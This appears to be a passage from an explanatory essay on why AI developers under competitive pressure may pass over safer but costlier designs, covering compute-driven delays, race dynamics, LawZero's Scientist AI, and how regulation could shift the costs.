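If two designs were equally capable at the same cost, a developer could choose the safer one without losing anything. The choice is harder if the safer one costs more. While the computation used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, a design that needs 20% more computation falls about six weeks behind, and one that needs twice as much falls about five months behind. A company with a six-month lead could accept either delay and stay ahead, but one level with its rivals might feel unable to accept even six weeks.

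One careless developer may be enough to cause a disaster. If ten companies each have an 80% chance of choosing the safer design, and they choose independently, the chance that all ten choose it is only 11%. Christiano raised this problem in 2016. Even if nearly everyone agreed to hold their systems back, a few who broke the agreement could quickly overtake the rest.

Companies change designs when it saves them money, as Moonshot AI and Alibaba did with hybrids. Scientist AI would let companies keep much of their data and software. Bengio thinks it might be more capable than today's models, because it would have to break its reasoning into steps that support each other, as in a proof. LawZero has yet to show that it is more capable, and plans to start with models of fewer than about 10 billion parameters.

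Governments could also change the costs. If a developer had to provide good evidence of safety before releasing a system, a design that made the evidence easier to produce might be cheaper overall, even if it took more computation to train.

Developers and regulators need to know which design is safer, and they can't learn this from equal scores on ordinary tests, because two designs that do the same job can fail in different ways. A company under pressure will probably choose by price unless somebody has already looked for those differences.
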